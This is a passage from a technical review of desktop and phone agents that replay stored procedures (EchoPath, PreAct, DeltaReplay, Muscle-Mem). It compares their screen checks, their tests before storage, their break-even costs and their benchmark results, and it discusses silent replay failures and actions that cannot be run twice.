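It looks for the first difference before it starts. The start-state test checks whether the current screen is a plausible starting point, using the stored picture of the first target that the procedure clicks. Zhao and colleagues tried it on 50 procedures:

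| Screen shown to the test | Correct response | Correct in |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded starting screen | Accept | 49 of 50 |
| The screen after optional opening steps | Accept | 46 of 50 |
| A screen from a different application, where possible | Reject | 39 of 50 |

The last row shows a weak result. The test let through 11 of 50 unsuitable screens, most or all of them from the wrong application. A new release of the right application would usually look much more like the recording, so the test is unlikely to detect a modest redesign.

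### Searching for the target

For each click, EchoPath stores small pictures of the target and its surroundings, along with the exact point of the click within them. During replay, it slides each picture across the current screen and measures the match at every position. It tries 31 sizes, from half to twice the original. If C is the stored picture and Q the part of the screen under it, both as lists of grey values, the score is usually their correlation:

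γ = max(0, ⟨Q − Q̄, C − C̄⟩ / (‖Q − Q̄‖ ‖C − C̄‖))

Q̄ and C̄ are the average grey values. The score is 1 if the light and dark areas fall in the same pattern, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated or reversed. For a nearly uniform picture, such as a plain patch of toolbar, EchoPath compares the grey values directly.

EchoPath accepts the best match only if its score is at least 0.78 and at least 0.02 higher than the next-best match elsewhere on the screen. Suppose the recorded target is a pencil icon, and the new screen has a pencil beside every client's name. The best match might score 0.99 and the next 0.98, a difference of only 0.01, so EchoPath does not click. MobiAgent's box check has no such protection against look-alikes.

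If EchoPath accepts a match, it scales the click point with the picture. For example, if it finds an 80 by 40 pixel picture at 1.25 times its original size, with the top-left corner at (1000, 600), the match measures 100 by 50 pixels, and a click recorded at the picture's centre goes to (1050, 625).

A target can move or change size without much effect on the formula's score. But a dark theme that turns black text on white into white text on black reverses the pattern, so the score drops to 0 and the search fails, even though a user would still recognise the screen.

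When the search fails, EchoPath asks a model for help with that step and instructs it not to work on the rest of the task. The model sees the current screen and the stored pictures, and it can return the target's new position. If a dialog covers the target, the model can instead choose one button to dismiss the dialog or continue past it. EchoPath also instructs the model to make a safe choice, but the model has to judge what is safe, which is hard in a case like the travel-rules dialog.

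If the procedure itself no longer fits, for example because a required document isn't open, EchoPath returns the whole task to the model to plan again, with or without the old procedure as a reference.

### A smaller screen and a fuller store

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues recorded procedures on a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen and replayed them at 1600 by 900, so that copied coordinates would often miss their targets. The tasks came from OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks with automatic checks of the result.

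| Agent | Tasks completed | Median tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoPath with GPT-5.5 | 91.2% | 20,370 | 127.5 s |
| EchoPath with Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.8% | 30,503 | 139.3 s |
| EchoPath with Kimi K3 | 87.3% | 19,928 | 130.5 s |
| Synapse with GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 586,386 | 315.7 s |

Synapse puts past runs into the model's prompt and lets the model choose every action. With the same model, EchoPath completed about as many tasks using 29 times fewer tokens. The tests repeated tasks the agent had already completed once, so the success rates are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar tasks.

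Zhao and colleagues also tested the picture search on its own, with 200 recorded clicks. On the original screenshots, it accepted 191 and found the exact point for each. After they resized each screenshot by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.6, it accepted 190 and came within two pixels of the right point on 188 of those. Most refusals involved repeated or nearly identical controls. Every screenshot still contained the original target, so the test did not cover redesigned buttons.

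A third test added up to 500 unrelated procedures to the 159 already in the store. EchoPath still chose the right procedure every time, but the average lookup time rose from 217 to 615 milliseconds. Choosing correctly is harder in a store kept through several application updates, because it may hold two versions of the same procedure with nearly identical descriptions, only one of them correct.

### Three updates to one button

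Suppose an agent exports a sales report every Friday by pressing a button labelled "Export", which saves a file on the employee's computer. The table shows how the checks would respond to three updates.

| Update | MobiAgent reads the old box | MobiMem looks for the element | EchoPath searches the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The button moves | The content differs, so the model takes over | It finds the button and replay continues | It finds the button and replay continues, unless a look-alike is too close a match |
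| "Export" becomes "Download report" | The content differs, so the model takes over | The text no longer matches, so the model probably takes over | The picture probably fails to match, and a model looks for the button |
| "Export" now publishes the report on a page that clients can see | The content is the same, so the agent presses it | The element is the same, so the agent presses it | The picture is the same, so the agent presses it |

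MobiAgent handles the move safely but slowly, while EchoPath can keep replaying. However, EchoPath is more likely to accept a target that has changed, because its search can use a wide picture that includes the button's neighbours, and a change to one button may have little effect on that picture's score. If the changed part accounts for a share f of the variation in brightness, and the new content is equally varied but unrelated to the old, the correlation is about 1 − f. With a threshold of 0.78, EchoPath could accept a picture in which about a fifth of the variation has changed. That helps if the designers have only redrawn an icon, but if they have put a "Delete" icon where "Export" used to be, the click could land on "Delete". MobiAgent's box check would probably catch this, because it reads only the content of the target's own box.

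The third update passes all three checks, just as the "Done" button in the to-do app passed REBASE's check before the tap. A model reading the screen afresh would probably fail too, because it would also see a button labelled "Export" and press it.

A later step may reveal the mistake. MobiAgent would detect it if the next target were missing from its box, and EchoPath can reject a procedure when the new screen contradicts the recorded result. But the clients may have seen the report by then, and if "Export" was the last step, MobiAgent has no next box to check. Wu and colleagues address this by comparing screens after every action.

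The Shanghai laboratory has since added a check after each action. *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject* (Bai, Zhang and Feng, 2026) requires evidence of the intended result, because a page change alone proves little. If the user asks for two milk teas and the recorded order was for one, the agent changes the quantity and then checks that the screen shows 2.

### What the tests changed

None of these experiments recorded a procedure on one release of an application and replayed it on the next. Zhang et al. and Liu et al. varied the tasks. Zhao et al. changed the screen resolution, resized screenshots, added procedures to the store and ran the start-state test on the wrong screens. They say their results don't yet establish that EchoPath can handle broad interface changes, and they recommend it for workplaces that control application versions, fonts and themes.

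Bai, Zhang and Feng list layout and workflow changes as one of six reasons a stored action may fail, but they tested three others: a different phone state, a different value in the request, and different wording. As an example of a different phone state, a recording that turns on dark mode by tapping a switch will turn it off if it is already on. On four phones, their full system completed 93 to 98 percent of tasks when the phone's state had changed, 38 to 45 percentage points more than plain replay. These results show that checks and fallback help in general, but a changed setting is easier to read from the screen than a button that now does something different.

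The closest evidence from real updates is Wu and colleagues' experiment, in which broken steps often failed silently. MobiMem checks ID, class and text, which are similar to REBASE's fingerprint, so it would probably approve many of the same steps. EchoPath's result is harder to predict because a new visual style could make its search fail even if every button still does the same thing.

A direct comparison would help, but Bai, Zhang and Feng could not find a public copy of EchoPath's code when they looked. Zhao and colleagues do give an address for it.

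## PreAct: programs that check the screen and are tested before they are kept

In EchoPath, an evaluator checks the agent's original run before a model shortens it for storage. PreAct, which Li of Pine AI published in June 2026, tests the stored procedure itself. A model turns a successful run into a program. PreAct then resets the application, runs the program from the start, and keeps it only if the task is done at the end. PreAct also checks the screen before each action during later replays, but the test before storage made a much bigger difference in Li's experiments.

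### A program for adding a contact

Li's paper includes one program in full. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compiled it from a run in which an agent added a contact named Emilia Gonzalez to an Android phone. The program has seven states joined by actions, and its parameters are the first name, last name and phone number.

| State | What must be on the screen | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts list open | The button for creating a contact | Tap it |
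| Empty form open | A text field with the hint "First name" | Type the first name |
| First name entered | A text field with the hint "Last name" | Type the last name |
| Last name entered | A text field with the hint "Phone" | Type the number |
| Number entered | The selector reading "Mobile" | Tap it |
| Phone type chosen | The toolbar button "Save" | Tap it |
| Contact saved | Nothing (a marker for the end of the task) | None |

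The replay waits up to five seconds for the create button and two or three seconds for each later element. If the element appears, the replay performs the action immediately.

Each check looks for the element that the next action needs, which doesn't necessarily confirm that the last action worked. The "Last name" field is on the form from the start, so finding it doesn't show that the program has typed the first name. Li's introduction mentions a check that the name field contains the typed value, but this program has no such check. If the form dropped the text, every check would still pass.

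Looking for the next element does catch some errors. In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, the model GLM 5.3 Flash wrote a program for the same task that added all 30 contacts in one test but failed five times out of five on a rebuilt copy of the phone. The on-screen keyboard had stayed open and hidden the phone field from the accessibility tree, so the program typed the number into the field for the phone type and raised no error. Li's program would probably have stopped there, because it requires a text field with the hint "Phone".

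### Select, replay, fall back, recompile

When a new request arrives, a model reads it along with the descriptions of the stored programs and picks one program or none. Li tested this with 45 reworded requests for 15 stored programs. The model found a suitable program for 34 requests and picked nothing for the other 11, which only means that those tasks have to be solved from scratch. A simpler method that compares texts numerically found a suitable program every time, once Li had tuned its threshold.

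Choosing a program is harder when none in the store suits the task. Li built a store from six desktop tasks and then gave the agent 30 different ones. The agent completed an average of 16.7 tasks over three runs, compared with about 20 in a single run without the store. For one e-mail task in Thunderbird, the model picked a program for clearing Chrome's history.

After the model picks a program, PreAct replays it state by state. If a check fails or an action raises an error, the agent takes over from the current screen and finishes the task. A model then compiles the new run into a program, which PreAct tests. If the program passes, it replaces any older one for the same kind of task.

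This loop handles visible changes well. If an update to the contacts app changes "First name" to "Given name", the check on the form fails after three seconds, the agent fills in the form itself, and the next request for a new contact uses a program that looks for "Given name". The user loses about a minute.

If the update instead adds a dialog after "Save", asking whether to store the contact on the phone or in an online account, the replay ends with the dialog still open. The last state has nothing to check, so PreAct counts the task as done without evaluating the result. PreAct tests a program only after the agent has solved a task from scratch, so a program that goes stale without failing a check stays in the store, and PreAct reuses it for later requests.

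Unlike REBASE's patches, the stored program has no version number, so a program for the new release could replace one still needed on phones running the old release. Li points out that a program can branch, for example to handle a confirmation dialog that only some versions show, but did not test this on two versions of an app.

### Programs that finish without doing the task

Li calls the main target of the test a lossy replay. The program carries out every action and reports success, but the task isn't done. Li logged five of them:

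- The program for adding a contact filled in the form and pressed "Save", but no contact existed afterwards.
- A program for creating a folder in the note-taking app Markor left no folder in the expected place.
- A program for clearing Chrome's history left the browser in the wrong state.
- Two programs for the spreadsheet LibreOffice Calc produced a wrong formula and a chart with the wrong properties.

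On the desktop, the formula program failed in all five repetitions, the chart program in four and the Chrome program in two. A single trial could therefore have let the Chrome program through.

To pass the test, a program must reach its last step without an error, and the benchmark's own evaluator must mark the task as done. PreAct requires both because a program may reach its last step without achieving anything, and the evaluator may approve a program whose actions had no effect if an earlier step had already produced the right result.

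Li traces the faulty programs to the compiler. An audit of 58 stored Android programs found 16 that handled tasks such as editing or deleting but lacked a step to go back to the previous page. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* found first drafts even less reliable. Of 20 attempts to compile a program, 3 passed the test at once, and another 8 passed after a model had revised the code. The revision step follows *AutoRPA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent completes the failed task and uses its run to correct the program. PreAct instead discards a program that fails and waits for the next occasion.

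PreAct's test is also narrower. It reruns the task that the agent has just solved, so a program that had stored Emilia Gonzalez's number as fixed text would pass and then give the next contact the same number. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* requires success on three tasks with different inputs. The program that failed on the rebuilt phone because of the open keyboard had still passed this test.

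Other systems also run skills before storing them. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, lists more than a dozen such systems and describes their tests as precise but narrow. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) adds that passing may show only that a skill doesn't fail immediately. *SkillCraft* (2026) uses a simpler test that checks only the output, rejecting a skill if more than half of the fields it returns are unknown, empty or zero. This would catch a program that read nothing from the page, but not one that read the wrong row of a table.

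### Second runs with and without the test

Li had agents attempt a set of tasks twice, starting with an empty store and keeping the programs from the first run for the second. In half of the experiments PreAct tested each program before storing it, and in the other half it stored every program. The tasks came from AndroidWorld, from the desktop benchmark OSWorld, and from the administration pages of an online shop in WebArena.

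| Benchmark | Tasks | Repetitions | Solved with the test, first → second run | Solved without the test, first → second run | Gain from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15 | 5 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 11.0 → 9.6 | 2.6 |
| OSWorld | 6 | 5 | 5.0 → 5.2 | 5.2 → 2.8 | 2.6 |
| WebArena | 12 | 4 | 6.0 → 2.0 | 5.75 → 0 | 1.75 |

The last column compares the two changes. On AndroidWorld, agents solved 1.2 more tasks in the second run with the test and 1.4 fewer without it, a difference of 2.6.

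Some of that difference probably comes from luck in the first runs. The store was empty then, so the test should have made little difference, yet the agents without it solved 1.2 more Android tasks, which left more room for their score to drop in the second run. In the second runs alone, the agents with the test solved 1.4 more tasks on AndroidWorld, 2.4 more on OSWorld and 2.0 more on WebArena. The Android gain is smaller than Li's figure suggests.

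The samples are small, with 33 tasks overall and only six on OSWorld. The agents with the test did better in all five pairs of runs on AndroidWorld and all five on OSWorld. If the test had no effect, the probability of all five pairs favouring it would be (1/2)⁵, or about 0.031. On WebArena three pairs favoured the test and one was a tie, which gives 0.125. Li also pools the 13 pairs, which gives about 0.0001, but cautions that repetitions on one platform are not independent.

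Li argues that similar gains on three platforms reflect how often the compiler produces faulty programs, whatever the platform. Measured as shares of the tasks, though, the gains Li reports are less alike, at 43 percentage points on OSWorld, 17 on AndroidWorld and 15 on WebArena.

The fall on WebArena, even with the test, has a different cause. Most of those tasks are questions, such as which product sold best in 2022. The compiled programs read the answer from a page whose contents had changed by the time of the test, so the test rejected about 83 percent of them. It rejected 89 percent when Li used Gemini 3 Flash as the compiler. Without the test, all 48 replays in the second runs gave wrong results.

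### Muscle-Mem, Workflow-Use and the missing fallback

Li compared PreAct with two earlier tools, Muscle-Mem and Workflow-Use, on the same 12 web tasks. edunteman (2025) introduced Muscle-Mem in a *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News. It records an agent's tool calls, repeats them when the task returns, and falls back to the agent if something unusual happens. Gregor and Magnus (2025) announced Workflow-Use in another *Show HN* post two days later. It turns a user's demonstration in the browser into a script, and is meant for businesses that want to run one workflow a million times without it breaking.

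Every system used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran four times. The table gives the average number of tasks solved out of 12.

| System | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle-Mem | 7.0 | 6.25 |
| Workflow-Use | 7.0 | 0 |
| PreAct without the test | 5.75 | 0 |
| PreAct with the test | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| PreAct with the test and a fallback for rejected programs | 7.25 | 6.25 |

PreAct with the test solved 2.0 tasks in the second run, less than a third of Muscle-Mem's 6.25. The test had correctly rejected most of the programs, but PreAct then had nothing to run for those tasks and gave up on them. It solved no tasks in two of the four repetitions.

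Muscle-Mem's replays were also unreliable, with no usable recording found for 50 to 67 percent of the tasks. But a failed replay stopped after about 30 seconds, and the agent then solved the task from scratch. Li gave PreAct the same fallback, so it starts the agent whenever testing has left no program for a task. PreAct then also solved 6.25 tasks, and its drop from the first run was statistically indistinguishable from Muscle-Mem's (p ≈ 0.84).

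This restored the success rate, but the second runs used about 65,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 in the first, because the agent was working out most tasks again. The stored programs contributed little on these pages, and both systems did well because they could complete the tasks without them.

Muscle-Mem can check the environment during replay, although Li describes it as replaying blindly. According to the documentation of hypermodern-dev's *muscle-mem*, a developer can attach a check before or after any action. The check captures some feature of the environment when the agent first acts and compares it with the same feature at replay. The developer has to decide which features matter. Li's comparison therefore shows how Muscle-Mem performs as a plain cache, and it might perform better with good checks.

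By October 2025, Muscle-Mem's makers had relaunched the idea as Butter. In their *Show HN* post, they wrote that customers were content with their old automation scripts and "just want AI to handle the edge cases". PreAct ended up with a similar arrangement on the web tasks, except that most cases there were edge cases.

### Checks during replay made little difference

Li also removed the checks before each action and let the programs run straight through, as a recorded macro would. In three matched pairs of runs on AndroidWorld, agents with the checks solved one more task than agents without them in the first and third pairs, and the same number in the second. The average gain was 0.67 tasks out of 15.

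Li reports p = 0.125, which counts the tie as a win for the checks. If ties are left out, as Li did for WebArena, p is (1/2)² = 0.25. Neither figure is strong evidence. With only three pairs, even three clear wins would give p = 0.125.

Li's explanation is that the screens in these short tasks rarely differed from the expected ones, so the checks had little to catch. Each repeat run used the same version of the app as the first run, so the experiment doesn't show how much the checks help after an update, when they matter most. In Wu and colleagues' tests on real app updates, checks on the device greatly reduced the number of stale steps.

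Li also expects the checks to improve how a replay fails, since a replay stopped by a check leaves the agent on a known screen, while an unchecked one may keep clicking. The number of solved tasks reflects this difference only if the extra clicks spoil the task.

Checks also miss some failures. In the experiment with staged screen changes in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, about 42 percent of failures raised no error for programs written by GLM, 13 percent for DeepSeek and 29 percent for Qwen. An agent that falls back only after an error would have accepted those results.

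### How long a program must last to pay for itself

Testing a new program took longer than solving the task. On Android, an agent typically solved a task in 47 seconds, and the test took another 76 seconds, about 1.62 times as long. On OSWorld, the solve took 65 seconds and the test another 141, or 2.17 times as long.

Replays ran at least 8.5 times as fast as fresh solves. Such a replay takes 1/8.5 ≈ 0.12 of a solve and saves about 0.88. The number of replays needed to repay the test on Android is then

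1.62 / 0.88 ≈ 1.8

so a program must survive about two. The same sum gives three replays for OSWorld. Li measured the speed of replay on WebArena and the cost of the test on the other two platforms, so these are rough estimates. At 13 times the speed, the top of Li's range, the Android figure is still two.

Li says the first recurrence repays the cost. On these figures, that cannot be true of running time, because one replay saves at most the time of one solve, and the test takes longer than that on both platforms. It may be true of model fees, since the replay inside the test makes no model calls.

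Replaying the typical Android task at web speed would take about six seconds, so most of the 76 seconds probably goes to resetting the phone and evaluating the result. Li describes this overhead as nearly fixed. If so, a longer task would make up for it in fewer replays, and one replay could be enough for a task that takes an agent ten minutes.

Rejected programs add to the overhead. If a share p of programs passes, an average of (1 − p)/p programs fail for each one PreAct keeps. On WebArena, where 17 percent pass, that is about five failures. If every test added as much overhead as on Android, a stored program would have to save the equivalent of about 9.5 solves to break even, which takes 11 replays.

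*Agentic Compilation* (2026), which compiles web tasks, uses a simpler formula in which a workflow needs the model only once, however many times it runs. That leaves out updates. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* includes them, and its reasoning comes down to a short sum. Suppose a program costs B to produce and c′ to use, while a fresh solve costs c. If the program lasts for L uses and an update breaks it on the last one, the total cost is B + Lc′ + c, because the agent has to solve that last task itself. Solving everything afresh costs Lc. The program pays for itself if

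L > (B + c) / (c − c′)

For PreAct on Android, taking one solve as the unit, this gives 2.62/0.88 ≈ 3, so the program needs two successful replays before it breaks.

*When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* measured the same costs in tokens, weighted by price, for programs written by GLM:

| Task | Producing the program | Solving afresh | Using the program | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a contact | 137,000 | 98,700 | 425 | 2.4 |
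| Add a calendar event | 3,424,000 | 314,000 | 640 | 11.9 |

The calendar program cost so much because the model had to revise it before it passed. Without updates, the 11 programs that passed broke even after 1.4 to 15.5 uses, or 4.4 to 18.7 if the three agent runs behind each program are counted. Earlier estimates also vary widely. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* gives about 4 uses for Chen and colleagues' programs. *Compiled AI* (2026) gives about 17 transactions, since generating the code took 9,600 tokens and each transaction would otherwise have used 552. These studies count different parts of the cost, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

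Whether a program lasts that long depends on how often updates break it. In the app that Coppola and colleagues followed, each release broke 3 to 4 percent of the recorded tests. At 3.5 percent, a program would survive about 29 releases on average. For a monthly task in an app with monthly releases, both programs in the table would easily last long enough. If the app had four releases a month, the chance of a break between uses would rise to about 13 percent, and the average life would fall to between seven and eight uses, which is enough for the contact program but not for the calendar program.

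The formula leaves out changes in the success rate. GLM's calendar program added the right event in all 30 test cases, while the agent working from scratch did so in 14. A program like that may be worth keeping even if it never saves a token. Silent failures make a program less valuable than the formula suggests, because someone has to find and undo the mistakes, and the formula applies only if the agent notices every break.

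### Actions that cannot be run twice

Li acknowledges that the test assumes the software can reset the application. Benchmarks start every task from a prepared state, so running a program again does no harm, but real accounts can seldom be reset. If PreAct tested a program for the monthly taxi claim, it would file the same claim again. Testing a program that sends a message would send it twice, and testing a payment could charge the card twice.

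*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an action reversible if the software can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent copy. A database change that the software can roll back is reversible, but sending an e-mail or deleting a file from a remote store that the software doesn't control is not. By this definition, the last click in many office workflows is irreversible even when the earlier ones are harmless.

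Li suggests replacing the rerun with a check that only reads the final state, a trial run in a closed environment, or a rollback of the changes.

A read-only check is the easiest to add. *Task-State Governance* (2026) assigns it to a separate model that doesn't share the agent's reasoning and looks only at fresh screenshots. That model must find visible evidence of the requested change and check that protected fields still show their old values. For the taxi fare, it could confirm that one new claim appears as "Submitted" and that the older claims are unchanged. But this shows only that the agent's original run worked. The program compiled from that run is still untested, and Li's faulty programs all came from successful runs.

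The same check could be more useful after replays. PreAct evaluates nothing after a normal replay, so checking the final screen would catch some programs that have silently gone stale. This would take one or two model calls per replay, far fewer than solving the task from scratch.

A trial run without real effects can test a program, but only against what the simulation reproduces. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) simulates a written workflow and its compiled version separately and compares the two. In one case, the comparison showed that the compiled version checked whether a referral message existed but not whether it came from a qualifying source. A similar simulation could find a missing step in an expense program, but it could not show that the real portal had dropped the text from a field, which is how the contact program failed.

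Rollback works where the software controls the data. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) restores files after a failed step, adding about 1.8 seconds to each operation. For outside services, the software would need a way to reverse every action, such as shutting down a cloud server it had just started, but a sent e-mail can't be reversed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback.

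A developer could also postpone the test until the next real request. In December the agent would run November's program on the new taxi receipt, stop before "Submit", and let the employee check the form. This trial would not create a duplicate claim. *Dynamic Agent Skills* describes a related approach, in which a library judges its skills by how they perform in use, and warns that such a library may admit harmful skills before enough evidence has accumulated. The submission would still be untested, so the trial would miss a review page that an update had added after the "Submit" button.

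## DeltaReplay: replay, adapt or discard, decided at each step

PreAct abandons a stored program at the first failed check, and the agent works out the rest of the task without it. If an update has changed one screen out of ten, the steps after that screen are probably still right, but PreAct no longer uses them. *DeltaReplay* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent from Tsinghua University that can return to its recording after such a step. At each step, the system chooses whether to replay the recorded action, replay it with new values, or ignore the recording and let the base agent act. It never edits the recordings.

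### Judging a record whole or step by step

A recorded run rarely fits the next request exactly. Two runs that add an expense may share every tap and differ only in the amount. An agent that replays the whole record enters the old amount, while one that discards it has to work out every tap again. Bai, Chen and colleagues conclude that both decisions are wrong. Whether a step can be reused depends on the new task and the current screen, so it varies within a single record.

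Mi, Feng and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Darwinian Memory*. One change on the screen can invalidate a workflow stored as a single sequence, so they store short subtasks instead. Bai, Zhang and Feng, who published in the same month as the Tsinghua group, also decide at each step. They describe selective replay, the use of new values and fallback as established techniques. The criticism fits some earlier systems better than others. EchoPath accepts or rejects a procedure before running it, although it can repair a single click. MobiAgent tests each tap, and MobiMem resumes replay after a step that needs a new value.

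It can also make sense to judge a record as a whole, because steps depend on one another. For example, pressing "Save" is right only if the form above it is complete. PreAct can test a complete program before storing it, but an agent that mixes replayed steps with fresh ones may produce a new, untested sequence each time.

### Two properties and three cases

For each recorded step e, the agent needs to know two things at the current step t. Executability, written μₜ(e), is the action on the current screen that does what the recorded action did. It is empty (⊥) if there is no such action, or if the step contains a value from the old task that is wrong for the new one. Applicability, written ρₜ(e), is 1 if the step's operation would advance the new task from the current screen, and 0 if it would not. Together they give three cases:

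- **Direct:** some step has ρₜ(e) = 1 and an executable action, so the agent should replay it.
- **Partial:** some step has ρₜ(e) = 1, but no such step has an executable action. The agent should choose a new action with the record as a guide.
- **Inapplicable:** every step has ρₜ(e) = 0, so the agent should ignore the record.

A step can be executable without being applicable, for example when a button is still on the screen but pressing it no longer does what the task needs. The agent can't observe either property and has to estimate both, so it may treat such a step as direct, press the button and fail silently.

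### An expense with a new amount and a new page

Suppose the store holds a run for "Add the expense Taxi with the amount 42.50", and the user now asks for "Add the expense Taxi with the amount 38.00". Since the recording, the developers have added a page after the "New" button, where the user chooses between "Personal" and "Business". The table shows how DeltaReplay's rules would handle the run.

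| Step in the new run | What DeltaReplay finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the expense app | It has no position in the record yet, so a model picks the matching step | Replay, after one model call |
| Press "New" | The screen and the button match | Replay |
| Choose "Business" | The page resembles no recorded screen | Discard, and the base agent chooses |
| Type "Taxi" | The form matches, and "Taxi" is in both requests | Replay |
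| Type "38.00" | The recorded "42.50" is only in the old request | Adapt, with the new amount |
| Press "Save" | The screen and the button match | Replay |
| Declare the task complete | A decision to finish always belongs to the old task | Discard, and the base agent decides |

DeltaReplay finds the new amount by aligning the two requests word by word and pairing the parts that differ, here 42.50 and 38.00. It finds new labels the same way, so if the old run tapped "Friday" and the new request mentions Monday, it looks for an element labelled "Monday". The method needs no model call, but it fails if the request only implies the value, as "tomorrow" implies a date. In that case, the base agent performs the step.

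DeltaReplay adapts a step only when the problem is an outdated value. If the recorded target is missing from the screen, it leaves the step to the base agent, even though the step may still apply.

### Matching the screen, the target and the step

DeltaReplay compares the current screen with the recorded one in three ways. It measures how similar the visible text is in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. It also compares the sets of element structures on the two screens, A and B, by their overlap:

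J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

While the agent follows a record, the text score must exceed 0.60 and the overlap 0.70. When the agent has lost its place and searches the record, the thresholds rise to 0.65 and 0.80. A third score compares the text character by character, and a result of at least 80 out of 100 is enough by itself.

These thresholds allow considerable change. If the recorded screen has 20 different structures and an update adds three, the overlap is 20/23 ≈ 0.87, which passes. Adding eight would still pass while the agent is following the record, since 20/28 ≈ 0.71.

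If the screen matches, DeltaReplay looks for the recorded target by its surroundings in the element tree. A button that was element 23 on the old screen and is element 26 on the new one still counts as the same button. If the step contains no old value, DeltaReplay then replays it without a model call.

If the screen doesn't match, DeltaReplay collects up to eight recorded steps whose screens resemble the current one. A model receives the goal, the actions so far, the current screen and these candidates, and it picks the next step or rejects them all. Its instructions include a warning against repeating a step whose effect is already visible. When the record comes from a different task in the same app, the model makes a new choice at every step, and DeltaReplay reuses only navigation steps.

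### Gains when the store holds the right task

Bai, Chen and colleagues tested one instance of each of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks. The store held 42 successful runs, each from a different task template (a task pattern whose details vary). The table gives the results with Qwen3.8-Flash. In the "records in the prompt" method, the agent reads the most similar recorded steps before each action.

| Closest record in the store | Tasks | Base agent | DeltaReplay | Records in the prompt | Seconds per step, base agent → DeltaReplay |
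|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 20 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 21.7 → 9.3 |
| Same template, other values | 22 | 63.6% | 86.4% | 77.3% | 19.5 → 12.6 |
| Another task in the app | 48 | 39.6% | 41.7% | 25.0% | 27.9 → 24.8 |
| None from the app | 26 | 30.8% | 34.6% | 11.5% | 23.1 → 19.0 |
| All | 116 | 49.1% | 56.9% | 41.4% | 24.8 → 19.7 |

DeltaReplay solved nine more tasks than the base agent, and seven of that net gain came from the 42 tasks with a record of the same task or template. On those 42 tasks, DeltaReplay alone solved eight and the base agent alone solved one. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. In the group with no record from the app, DeltaReplay runs the base agent, yet it solved one more task and took 4.1 seconds less per step, so differences of that size are noise.

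A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-30B, rose from 43.1 to 53.4 percent, but it was replaying runs that the stronger model had recorded. It also slowed from 9.3 to 11.3 seconds per step, because matching took longer than the thinking it replaced.

The times exclude reading the screen, performing the action and waiting for the app. Bai, Zhang and Feng found that preparing for actions and reading the screen afterwards could take 40 percent of an AndroidWorld run. A user would therefore notice a smaller speed-up than the fall from 21.7 to 9.3 seconds.

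Gains looked larger on SPA-Bench, a phone benchmark from which Bai, Chen and colleagues drew 60 tasks in Chinese apps. Success rose from 41.7 to 58.3 percent with Qwen3.8-Flash and from 23.3 to 48.3 percent with the smaller model. But the store was built from the same base-agent runs used as the comparison. A task had no record of its own only if neither model had solved it when the store was built, so the base agents were bound to score close to zero on those tasks. They would probably have solved some of them on a second attempt without memory. Nine of the ten tasks that DeltaReplay gained with Qwen3.8-Flash had no record of their own.

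Seven of the nine had a record of an easier version of the task with the same first steps. Reusing those steps plausibly explains part of the gain, but the experiment can't separate this effect from the luck of a second attempt.

### Irrelevant records in the prompt

The agent solved fewer tasks when the records added to its prompt were only weakly related to the task. With records from other tasks in the same app, it solved 12 of 48 tasks, compared with 19 without memory. With records only from other apps, it solved 3 of 26, compared with 8 without memory. The method set no minimum similarity for the records it retrieved, so the agent received five recorded steps at every turn even if none was useful. Bai, Chen and colleagues also adapted GUI-explorer, which puts descriptions of what recorded actions do into the prompt. Their version solved 14 of the 48 tasks and 6 of the 26.

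*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) offers an explanation. When a new task resembles a retrieved one, agents tend to produce a similar output, repeating the mistakes in the record. Recorded images can also distract agents. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) put full screenshots from past runs into an agent's prompt on OSWorld and used a model to label the errors in each task. By these labels, the agent misread screens in slightly fewer tasks, but the share of labelled tasks in which an action missed its intended target rose from 27.5 to 36.1 percent. The agent also overlooked operations hidden in menus more often. Storing only the part of the screen around each action raised task success by a third compared with storing full screenshots.

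Replay can do similar harm if the agent retrieves the wrong record. When Mi and colleagues retrieved subtasks by goal alone, ignoring the screen each one started on, success fell to 29.7 percent, below the 41.0 percent their agent reached without memory.

Relevant records in the prompt can still help. GUI-explorer solved 19 of the 22 same-template tasks, as many as DeltaReplay, though more slowly. Ying and colleagues found that their written memory neither helped nor hurt in a stock app the model already knew.

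### What happens without the checks

Bai, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system and repeated the 22 same-template tasks:

| Method | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the record word for word | 2 | 9.1% |
| Always follow the best recorded step, with no screen check or fallback | 10 | 45.5% |
| Base agent without memory | 14 | 63.6% |
| Full DeltaReplay | 19 | 86.4% |

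Word-for-word replay failed so often because the records contained values from other tasks. The full system needed 1.00 model calls per step, compared with 2.11 for the base agent. On 30 tasks whose only records came from other tasks in the app, the full system solved 15 and the base agent solved 13. Removing both the screen check and the model that picks the next step lowered the full system's total to 6. Each reduced version lacks at least two parts, so these results don't show how much the screen check contributes alone.

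Claude Fable 5.1 labelled 150 steps to measure how often single steps were wrong. It was shown the screens before and after each action, but not which route had produced the action.

| Route | Correct | No effect | Harmful | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 41 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Adapt | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Discard (base agent) | 37 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

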